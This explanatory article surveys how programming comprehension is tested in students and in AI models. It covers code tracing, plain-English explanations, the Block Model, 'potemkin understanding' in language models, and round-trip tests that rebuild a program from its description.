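# Testing whether AI models understand code or only explain it convincingly

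## How programming teachers test comprehension

Program comprehension is the ability to read code and work out what it will do and what it is for. Programmers need it to find errors, to change a program without breaking it and to build on other people's code. Large language models can describe almost any program fluently, but this is weak evidence of comprehension, because a plausible description may come from the names in the code or from the program's likeness to others in the model's training data. Researchers who want stronger evidence ask the model what the program will return for a given input, or how an edit to one line would change the result. They also ask it to extend the program without breaking it, or check whether its description is exact enough for someone to rebuild the program.

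Many of these tests come from programming education. Teachers found decades earlier that a student could hand in a working program, or say sensible things about one, with only a vague understanding of how it ran.

### An example program

The Python function below takes a list of numbers and returns the length of the longest unbroken run of positive ones. Its name doesn't indicate what it does.

```python
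def f(numbers):
    best = 0
    cur = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > 0:
            cur = cur + 1
            if cur > best:
                best = cur
        else:
            cur = 0
    return best
```

The variable `cur` holds the length of the run in progress and `best` the longest length so far. For the list 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7 the function returns 3, because 4, 5 and 6 form the longest run. Someone with pencil and paper can confirm this by writing down both variables after each number:

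| Number read | 3 | 1 | -2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cur` | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| `best` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Teachers call this tracing: working out, without running a program, the values its variables take and what it returns.

Someone might explain that the function counts the positive numbers in the list. That sounds right and predicts the correct answer for the list 1, 2, 3, but it wrongly predicts 6 for the longer list. An explanation is accurate if it is true of the program, and faithful if it is true of how the model reached its answer. A model that guessed 3 and then presented the table above as its reasoning would have given an accurate but unfaithful explanation. Both properties matter for a self-explanation, which is a model's own account of a program or of how it reached an answer about one.

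### Why working code is not enough

Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021), in *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, list common ways students produce working programs they don't understand. Students copy code from textbooks and internet forums, fiddle with an example until it happens to work, follow a teaching assistant's hints to the right answer, or plagiarise. Large courses depend on automatic graders, which run each submission on test inputs and check the outputs, so a program produced in any of these ways can score as well as one the student worked out.

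A failed programming task is also hard to interpret. In 2001 a working group of computing teachers, the McCracken group, set students at several universities a programming task, and most did far worse than expected. The popular explanation was that students lacked the problem-solving skill to break a task into parts and put the solved parts together. But a student who cannot follow existing code will also fail a writing task, and for a more basic reason. A second working group, at the computing-education conference ITiCSE, tested that possibility. Its report, *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (Lister, Adams and colleagues, 2004), examined whether students could read code, without asking them to write any.

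One study tested students with twelve four-option multiple-choice questions about short programs that loop over arrays (lists of fixed length). For some questions, students read complete code and worked out what value a variable would hold at the end. For others, they were told what the code was meant to do and picked the missing line. The study included 941 students in seven countries, 556 of whom received all twelve questions. The researchers also interviewed 37 students about their answers and collected students' scratch paper.

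They decided against asking students to explain the code because they thought a poor answer might reflect a lack of eloquence and not a lack of understanding, especially from students working in a second language. Language models are eloquent, so the concern with them is that a good answer might not reflect understanding.

Of the 556 students, 23% scored four or less, where random guessing would earn three on average. Another 27% scored ten or more. The researchers were most interested in the middle half, who answered enough questions correctly to show that they knew what a loop and an array were, but could not reliably carry a long chain of steps through to the end. Lister and colleagues call such knowledge "fragile", a term from earlier work by Perkins and Martin. More than half of the students came from one institution, which could have skewed the results. Without that institution, the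 bottom group grows to 29% and the top group shrinks to 20%.

On one question, understanding the gist of the code could lead students to the wrong answer. The code compares two short arrays and counts the numbers they share, but the loop stops before it reaches the first position in each, so the count is 2, not 3. About 65% of students got it right. Among those who scored between five and seven overall, roughly 30% chose 3. One interviewed student who chose 3 said the code "pretty much counts similar digits in the arrays", which is a fair summary. Eight students from the top quarter stepped through the same code line by line and all answered correctly, but none of them volunteered what the code was for. The interviews are too few to support much, but they suggest that a student can state a program's purpose or predict its behaviour without being able to do the other.

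In a sample of 56 students, those who wrote out a variable's changing values on scratch paper got about 75% of questions right, compared with 50% when the scratch paper was blank. Careful students may simply be better students, so this doesn't prove that tracing on paper causes success.

### Explaining code in plain English

The BRACElet project, a series of studies that followed up the 2004 work, added explain-in-plain-English questions, which the working group had avoided. Students read a piece of code, often with uninformative names, and describe its purpose in ordinary words.

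One student might write that the example function sets `best` and `cur` to 0, goes through the list, adds 1 to `cur` when the number is above 0, copies `cur` into `best` when `cur` is larger, resets `cur` to 0 when the number is not above 0, and returns `best`. Another might write that it finds the length of the longest run of positive numbers. Both answers are accurate, but a student could write the first by translating each line without understanding what the function does as a whole.

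Teachers grade explanations of code with SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general scale of how far a learner has connected the parts of a subject. An answer that describes the code line by line is multistructural, meaning that it covers the parts without connecting them. An answer that states the code's purpose is relational. When BRACElet researchers asked academics to explain one piece of code, almost all of them gave relational answers. Students who did well on the other tasks gave relational answers more often than students who did not.

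*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) includes a real multistructural answer about code that adds up the positive numbers in an array. Part of it reads "If values are bigger than zero, then x plus equal values", which is close to reading the symbols aloud. The same researchers point out that SOLO is hard to apply because a grader has to judge correctness and ambiguity as well as level. For instance, "It counts the positive numbers in the list" is relational in form but false for the example function. Trained graders can still agree fairly well. Two of the researchers independently sorted 200 answers to each of two questions into multistructural, relational and incorrect, and their agreement was 0.80 and 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A popular automatic method, which generates code from the student's answer and tests it, gives multistructural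 and relational answers the same mark.

### How tracing, explaining and writing relate

If students' skills in tracing, explaining and writing code always rose and fell together, teachers could test only the easiest one to assess. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) examined this with a first-semester Java exam that covered all three. Among the 38 students whose papers the researchers had permission to use, average marks were 77% for tracing code without loops, 48% for tracing loops, 40% for explaining code and 37% for writing it. The mark for explaining was low even though the students had seen model answers in lectures and knew that a statement of purpose earned more than a line-by-line account.

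Students' marks for writing code correlated with their marks for tracing loops at 0.63 and with their marks for explaining code at 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Marks for tracing code without loops had no significant relation to writing marks, perhaps because the questions were too easy to separate the students. Tracing loops and explaining together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing marks. Lopez and colleagues interpreted these results as a possible hierarchy, with knowledge of basic terms at the bottom, tracing and explaining in the middle, and writing at the top.

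The hierarchy became influential, but it has not held up well in detail. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, repeated the study with more than 600 students in a Python course and four exams instead of one. They compared 458 possible arrangements of four skills: tracing, explaining, writing, and putting jumbled lines of code in order. Arrangements similar to the original were among the best fits, but the original was not, and the best fits differed from exam to exam. They also calculated that it would have taken 1,131 students to rule out even one alternative to the 2008 model, a version with a single link missing.

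Students who trace code well also tend to explain and write it well, but nobody has shown from these data that one skill must come before another. The correlation is also too weak for one test to replace the others. Students' performance at tracing loops and explaining code accounted for less than half of the variation in the 2008 writing marks.

### The Block Model

Tracing and explaining are also broad labels. A question about one variable and a question about the whole program may both count as tracing, and a student can pass the first and fail the second. In 2008 the computing-education researcher Carsten Schulte proposed a finer map, the Block Model. It sorts comprehension by what the reader attends to (the program's text, its execution or its purpose) and by how much of the program is in view. The smallest unit is an atom, such as a single statement. Then come blocks, such as a loop,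 then the relations between blocks, and finally the whole program. That makes twelve cells, and each can have its own question. For the example function they might run as follows:

| | Text | Execution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Which names are variables? | What is `cur` just after the program reads -2? | What is the line `cur = 0` under `else` for? |
| Block | Which lines belong to the loop? | How many times does the loop repeat for a list of eight numbers? | What does the inner `if` achieve? |
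| Relations | Where does the returned variable get its first value? | What happens to `best` when `cur` drops to 0? | Why does the program need both `cur` and `best`? |
| Whole program | Where do the set-up, the loop and the result begin? | What does the function return for 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7? | What would be a good name for the function? |

An explain-in-plain-English question mostly tests the bottom right-hand cell of the Block Model, while a question about the returned value tests the cell to its left. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Understanding program comprehension using the Block Model*, a guide for teachers, links the model to a "holey quilt" theory, in which learners start with deep knowledge in some cells and fragile knowledge in others. Under this theory, a high score in one cell supports only a cautious guess about the cells next to it.

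### Questions about learners' own code

All the tests so far use code that a teacher chose. A question about learners' code is generated from a student's own program and put to that student. Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva proposed that computers could produce these questions in bulk. Software analyses the student's program, runs it on test inputs, and fills in templates such as "how many iterations does the loop on this line perform?" Because the student has just written the code, a wrong answer can't be blamed on unfamiliarity with it. Researchers have since asked language models such questions about programs the models wrote.

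In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) added handwritten questions to three exercises in an open online course for adults in Finland. About a third of the students struggled to explain programs they had just submitted. In the first exercise, which asked for a simple function, 27 of the 72 students whose function passed every automatic test got at least one of three questions about it wrong. In the second, which required one loop inside another, the figure was 20 of 66.

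Only 5% of the students failed to name the parameters of their own function, but 33% could not say where the parameter values came from when the function ran. In the loop exercise, which printed rocket countdowns, several students claimed that the inner loop printed "Lift off!" when their own code clearly showed that it did not.

Students who passed the tests for the first exercise but answered questions about it incorrectly also did worse later. They earned a median of 50% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 98% for students who got both right. The loop exercise showed no significant difference between these groups.

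These answers were free text, often in a second language, so the researchers could not always tell whether a student was confused or had only worded the answer badly. Multiple-choice questions remove most of that doubt. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners’ Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, used them with 291 engineering students who had already passed one programming course. The students wrote a program to average rainfall figures, then answered two or three deliberately simple questions generated from their own code, and 27% got at least one wrong. That share is close to the earlier one, but the questions and the students differed too much for a strict comparison.

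In a small recent experiment, students were better at predicting what their programs return than at tracing how they get there. Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners’ Code*, gave 18 students a 15-question test, almost all of it based on code they had submitted during the term. Seventeen correctly said what one of their functions would return for a given input, but 11 answered incorrectly when asked how many times a variable received a value during a run. (In the example function, with the eight-number list, the answer for `best` is four, counting the initial 0.) Students also got 13 of 36 answers wrong on questions about the sequence of values a variable took. They likely remembered what the function was for and could predict its result from that, without following the execution. Scores on the whole test still correlated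 with scores on a handwritten coding exam (0.78), so the questions measured something that matters for writing code.

### Finishing a task with an AI assistant

The common ways to get working code without understanding it used to be copying or trial and error. Using an AI assistant is faster, and several experiments have measured what users understand afterwards.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first unaided and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their average scores on a comprehension test about the application were 52% without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant passed all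 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

Fifteen people are too few to show that Copilot leaves comprehension unchanged. Everyone also used Copilot second, after they had become more familiar with the application, so some of the gain in speed may come from practice. That familiarity should have raised comprehension scores too, but they did not rise.

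Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested comprehension by asking 35 participants to find errors planted in three short Java methods. Each participant had written one method alone and another with the help of a chat model, and had read only a description of the third. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with the model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They were also quicker with the code they had written alone.

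People who write code with a model learn something about it, but less than if they had written it themselves. The gap is modest, and memory may explain part of it. For 59% of the errors they found in their own code, participants said they had remembered the original, compared with 34% for code made with the model. On tasks this small, using the model even looks worthwhile, since it saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching. Some participants expected the gap to widen in larger programs, which the experiment did not test.

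Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had the AI write code for them. In a study by Balepur and others, students who built a website with a coding agent, which writes and edits files by itself, could say much less about their own code than students who had used a chatbot. Alakmeh and others studied 21 people and found no major difference between those with and without AI.

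How people use the assistant may matter more than whether they have one. In the Copilot experiment, Qiao and colleagues split the participants by comprehension score and reviewed their session recordings. The higher-scoring group went back to inspect code right after writing it 4.7 times as often as the lower-scoring group. The lower-scoring group spent nearly three times as large a share of its time reading Copilot's responses. With only eight people in one group and seven in the other, we can't tell whether checking code improved comprehension or whether stronger programmers check more.

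## Whether exams made for people are valid for models

When a student answers twelve questions about loops and arrays, the teacher can infer something about how the student would answer many others. AI developers make the same inference when they report a model's score on a school exam, a medical test or a coding challenge. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference depends on a fact about people that may not be true of models.

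### The argument

1. Nobody can check every use of a concept. Someone who understands what a haiku is can define it, write one on any subject and sort any poem into haiku or not haiku. An exam samples a handful of these tasks.
2. A handful is enough for people because they misunderstand in few, structured ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake.
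3. Exam writers choose questions that people with the usual misunderstandings would get wrong. A person who answers all of them correctly has, in practice, understood the concept.
4. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. It could then pass the exam and fail elsewhere, so the exam is a valid test of models only if they misunderstand in the same ways as people.

Programming students fit the claim about people fairly well. ProgMiscon, an online catalogue of students' misconceptions, describes 30 for Python. One is the belief that Python always evaluates both sides of an `and`, when it skips the right side if the left is false. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) turned each misconception into two tracing questions, each with a wrong answer that a student who held it would choose. Students also make careless slips, which aren't systematic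 in this way. But slips mostly lower the scores of students who do understand, so they don't weaken a high score as evidence of understanding.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues state the argument formally. X is the set of all statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each x in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people actually hold, and F_l contains every interpretation that a model might have.

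A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every question in S must be f\*, so a person could answer them all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it somewhere else. Each x where the two differ is called a potemkin, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

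A keystone set is therefore a valid test of models if F_l equals F_h, though this condition is stricter than necessary. The test would still be valid if a model had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question.

For code, an interpretation is a reading of what a program does. Here are six readings of the example function from the previous section, with the value that each predicts for the list 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7:

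| Reading: the function returns... | Prediction |
|---|---|
| the length of the longest run of positive numbers (correct) | 3 |
| the number of positive numbers in the list | 6 |
| the length of the first run | 2 |
| the length of the last run | 1 |
| the length of the longest run, counting 0 as positive | 5 |
| the first number in the list | 3 |

If people held only the first five readings, this one question would be a keystone set, because each wrong reading gives a wrong answer. The last reading also gives 3. A teacher testing people can ignore it, because nobody who had looked at the loop would believe it, but the teacher can't be as sure that a model wouldn't. A more realistic worry is that a model might predict correctly for short lists but not long ones, or only while the variables keep their familiar names.

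### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. These were 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus.

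Each model then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, it decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote a new example under constraints, such as a passage about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. For the psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists decided the right answers by majority vote.

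The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate covers only the concepts that a model had defined correctly, and measures how often it then failed to use them:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is the highest of the three, but it reflects the fewest mistakes. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance. They didn't double the other two rates, because guessing would rarely produce a valid poem or game.

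Results also vary widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating examples of the psychological biases it had defined correctly, while Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL got every game-theory example wrong. Each of these results is based on one response per concept, so at most 11 responses. The game-theory prompts also required specific payoffs and sometimes required every number in the table to be different, so some of the failures may have come from difficulty meeting these constraints rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

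A definition is an easy keystone, and the researchers simulated harder ones by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly. Models that met the stricter requirement did only modestly better on ten further examples. This is more worrying than the headline rates because it suggests that a slightly longer exam doesn't fix the problem.

### Models that contradict themselves

A model that misapplies its own definition may have a wrong but consistent idea of the concept, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was a true instance.

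The incoherence score is again double the error rate, so the score of 0.22 means that models contradicted about 11% of their own examples. GPT-4o scored 0.64, or 32% contradictions, while o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 0.03. An earlier study also found that models often failed questions about AI-generated text and images. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Nouha Dziri, one of the study's researchers, called this "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate", because people need to understand something before they can write it correctly.

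With the same idea, the researchers could look for potemkins automatically in any subject. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and kept those that a model answered correctly. For each, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer. It then graded the answers in a fresh query. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

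The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, so a mistake is counted. When it accepts a wrong answer, the mistake goes uncounted.

The reasoning shows that the procedure undercounts mistakes, but not every mistake it counts comes from misunderstanding a concept. Some could come from arithmetic slips or ambiguous questions. This may help explain why o3-mini's rate under the automatic procedure was 0.66, higher than GPT-4o's 0.46, even though o3-mini almost never contradicted its own examples.

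### Criticism and newer evidence

In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected to using definitions as the keystone, since people can memorise them too. Nobody gave the same tasks to a human group to see how often people who define a concept correctly fail to use it. The critic also complained that doubling the scores makes them look worse, but mistakenly halved the generation and editing rates as well, which the researchers had not doubled.

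The student studies support the point about definitions. One student whom Lister and colleagues interviewed gave a fair summary of a program but still got its output wrong. So even for people, a correct explanation of code isn't enough to show understanding. This weakens the claim that no human would give the models' combination of answers. It doesn't affect the general argument, which requires only that some set of questions can test people's understanding and that models may pass it in other ways.

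The experiment also included no programming concepts, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. No one appears to have repeated it exactly with current models, but several studies have found similar gaps:

- *Mathematics.* In *CORE* (2025), researchers asked models that had failed an exercise to describe the concept behind it. In most cases, the models gave the correct definition.
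- *Physics.* In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with altered physical laws. None of 15 trials met the full standard. Typically, a model stated the altered law correctly and then calculated with ordinary physics.
- *Other people's beliefs.* *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models state what someone knows with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. Extra context or further training closed part of it.

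*KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean-language tests, separates missing knowledge from failure to apply it. Each matched set of questions requires the same knowledge at three levels of difficulty. Among three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37% of all failures at the easiest level to 77% at the hardest. When researchers supplied the knowledge, most errors at the middle level disappeared, but a larger share remained at the hardest level.

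The test closest to programming used definitions of software-engineering terms that researchers had falsified. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that every model tested missed the error in 69 of them. One false definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. A reasoning model filled in the missing condition without saying so and accepted the definition. A hurried human expert might make this particular mistake too.

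### Whether people and models find the same code hard

Whether an exam for programmers is valid for models depends on whether models fail with code in the same ways people do. The most direct check would compare their wrong answers with students'. Yeltekin cites a study by Liu and others that made this comparison for maths problems and found that models' errors did not match students'. Most research on code instead compares which programs are hard for people and which are hard for models. This is weaker evidence, because a person and a model can fail on the same program for different reasons.

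Older results conflict on how closely models resemble human programmers. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made familiar student mistakes, such as tracing a program incorrectly. But in *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023), students and models erred in opposite directions. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much better than students at finding bugs in faulty code, but they also reported many minor "bugs" in correct code. Comparisons of attention and confusion are mixed too. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) reports that models consistently focused on different parts of a programming task than programmers did. But in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025), code that was harder for models to predict also tended to produce signs of confusion in programmers' brain activity.

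**Obfuscated programs.** Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, reused an experiment in which 50 undergraduates predicted the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Each function came in five versions that did exactly the same thing:

- the original;
- one with meaningless names;
- one with misleading names;
- one whose steps an added control structure ran in the right order, so that the sequence was hard to see;
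- one that combined meaningless names with the added control structure.

The students' accuracy fell from 40% on the originals to 31% on the last version.

Seven small models (at most 8 billion parameters) attempted the same tasks. For the four reasoning models, the difficulty of a task correlated moderately with its difficulty for students (0.30 to 0.47), but for the other three the correlations were close to zero (0.02 to 0.10). This seems to be weak evidence that reasoning makes models fail more like people, because the highest correlation depends on a few successes. It came from Phi-4 Mini, which answered only 3% to 6% of questions correctly.

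Misleading names produced a clearer difference. The most experienced students scored 56% with misleading names and 40% with the originals, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and read the logic. They were a small subgroup of the 50 students, so their gain could be partly luck. No model improved, and the most accurate one, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 64% to 52%.

Effort also changed differently for students and models. Students took longer as soon as the names changed, but not much longer as the programs became more tangled, while the models' written reasoning generally kept getting longer.

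**Complexity measures.** Software engineers estimate how hard code is to read from counts such as its length and its number of branches and loops. If models struggled with the same features as people, these measures should predict the models' errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Python programs from a large public collection. Each model was given a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. The wrong outputs looked plausible because they came from running the same program on a different input.

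The researchers then used about 300 measures of the code, input and output to train a predictor of whether a model would answer correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even with the most useful measures selected, the predictor reached only 0.63, and much of its predictive power came from code length. A second predictor, given the raw code, input and output, reached 0.86. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that models follow patterns of their own that human measures do not capture.

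Part of that gap may have a simpler explanation. The weaker models' scores imply that they made most of their mistakes on one kind of question, either where the output was right or where it was wrong. The second predictor was a code model of a type that could do the original task with 82% accuracy after training, so it may have predicted errors partly by identifying the kind of question. The complexity measures are also only stand-ins for how hard people would find the questions, since no people took part.

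In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila found a much stronger link. They sorted 300 Python functions into three bands by complexity and asked two older code models for each function's output. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 94% right in the simplest band and 53% in the most complex. CodeLlama fell from 87% to 47%. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) found that language models also succeed less often at translating complex programs into formal models, which computers can check for errors.

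These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues told the models to return only the answer, with no reasoning. They also took all of their most complex functions from two harder benchmarks, so those functions may have been hard for reasons other than complexity. They did not separate complexity from length, and they cite work by Xie and others suggesting that traditional complexity measures capture models' difficulty less well once length is held constant. Long programs are harder for both people and models, but this similarity is too general to show that both misunderstand code in the same ways.

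*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 63 students and professional developers who had read Java code in an earlier study. After reading each piece of code, the participants said whether they understood it and answered questions about it. They said they understood the code 69.5% of the time, but answered at least half of the questions correctly only 50.2% of the time.

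The researchers used four methods to measure whether a model could understand a piece of code. In one, the model answered the same questions as the developers. In another, it summarised the code many times and the researchers checked whether the summaries agreed, assuming they would vary if the model did not understand the code. The other two methods used stronger models to check the summaries, because a model can be consistently wrong.

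Many models matched the developers' results with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 72%. The score was about 86% against professionals alone, and Rong and colleagues conclude that models align most closely with professionals. These scores are much less impressive than they look, because labelling every piece of code "understandable" would earn 72.6% overall, and several models did exactly that. Under one method, seven of the nine models had the same score against professionals, 86.4%, which suggests they did the same thing there. Professionals understood more of the code, so always answering "understandable" matched their results more often.

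Giving the same answer every time like this doesn't raise AUROC, which stayed close to 0.5 for the whole group. For professionals it rose as high as 0.74, but only for some models and at the most favourable settings. This is at best weak evidence that models and professionals find the same code understandable.

**Questions built from students' errors.** Exams of this kind may no longer be able to find current models' weaknesses. In Yeltekin's test, which was built on 30 known student misconceptions, the six frontier models, from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families, answered all 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. Without answer choices, they worked out the output correctly between 93% and 100% of the time. The programs are simple, but if the models have none of these misconceptions, any misunderstandings they still have must be of kinds the exam doesn't test.

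The models could also imitate students' misconceptions. When asked to answer as a student with a particular misconception, Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 97% of the time. A model can therefore make a human mistake without having the misconception behind it, so even a close match between models' and students' wrong answers would not show that they share the same misconceptions.

Models and people share some difficulties, such as long programs and tangled control flow. But the evidence is far from showing that a short exam that catches people's misunderstandings will also catch models'. Most of it comes from small or old models, so it also can't show that current models fail in strange ways. Until someone shows that they don't fail in such ways, a high score on the exam is weaker evidence that a model understands code than that a student does.

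### What "understanding" means in a test

If a short exam isn't enough, testers need another standard. A practical one is that a model understands a program to the extent that it can reliably predict and control the program's behaviour in cases it has not seen before. Prediction means working out what the program will do with a new input or after an edit. Control means changing the program to do something new without breaking the rest. For the example function, a model should be able to predict the result for a long list and the effect of changing `>` to `>=`, and to make the function find the longest run of negative numbers instead.

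By this standard, understanding comes in degrees, and a model can understand a program well enough for one purpose but not another. New cases also have to differ in kind. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model scoring 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. Those scores are weak evidence of how it would do on other kinds of questions, so testers need to vary names, structure, input length and the task itself.

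One objection is that these tests still measure only behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but only by looking up its replies. A model might similarly pass every test of prediction and control without understanding the code. Yeltekin raises a version of this worry, leaving open whether the models represent how a program runs or are only "stochastically simulating behavior".

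The usual reply is that a model can't look up the answers when the cases are numerous and new. There are 25.6 billion different lists of eight whole numbers between -10 and 9, and those are only the inputs of one length to one unedited function. A model that stays accurate across random samples of such cases, and across edits to the code, can't have stored all the answers, so it must be computing something that tracks how the program works. This is the part of understanding that matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with a program, even if the model has no inner experience of it.

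The reply is weaker against a more modest form of the objection. A model could use a shortcut that gives the right answer in every case the tester thought to try and the wrong answer in others. No finite test can rule this out, but testers can make it less likely by choosing cases where a shortcut and a correct reading of the program would give different answers.

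## Testing an explanation by rebuilding the program from it

An explanation of a program should let a reader predict what the program will do. Someone who knows only that the example function returns the length of the longest run of positive numbers should be able to write a function that gives the same results. To grade an explanation, researchers hide the original code, have a model write a new program from the explanation alone, and run both programs on the same inputs. This is a round-trip test, because it goes from code to words and back to code.

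### Why easier ways of grading are weak

Models write fluently about code whether or not they describe it correctly, so the easiest way to grade an explanation, reading it to see whether it sounds right, can miss errors. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small edits to Python programs and had models explain the versions before and after. One function returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element first. After the researchers changed it to return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Across 150 edits to short human-written programs, GPT-4's explanations reflected the change 49% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85%.

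Another way to test an explanation is to compare it with one that a person wrote. The usual measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences that two texts share. But two accurate explanations may share few words, and a wrong explanation may differ from the reference by only one, as when it says "the longest run of negative numbers" instead of "the longest run of positive numbers". The reference may also describe the code badly. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) gives the example of an edit that replaced `localhost` with `127.0.0.1`, the numerical address of the same machine. A model described the edit correctly three times, and each description was enough to reproduce it exactly. Their average BLEU score was below 2 out of 100, because the reference was a reviewer's comment about something else.

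A third way is to show a model both the code and the explanation and ask whether they match. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that this biases the judge, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to interpret the code as sorting. They cite a study in which a model judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that an executable check caught.

### The round trip, step by step

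1. A model reads the code and describes it in words.
2. The tester removes the code, usually leaving the function's name and inputs or the lines around the gap.
3. The same model or another one writes new code from the description.
4. The tester runs the original and the rebuilt program on the same inputs and compares the results.

Suppose a model describes the example function as "counts the positive numbers in the list". The rebuilt program might look like this:

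```python
def g(numbers):
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > 0:
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

A tester who tried only the list 1, 2, 3 would accept this false explanation, because both programs return 3. The longer list from the earlier sections exposes it, but isn't enough by itself either:

| Explanation | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest positive run (correct) | 3 | 3 |
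| Number of positive numbers | 3 | **6** |
| First number in the list | **1** | 3 |

Sometimes a description fits two different programs. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) gives the example of one program that returns a list's distinct values in order of first appearance and another that returns them sorted. Both return 1, 2, 3 for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, but for 3, 1, 3 the first returns 3, 1 and the second returns 1, 3.

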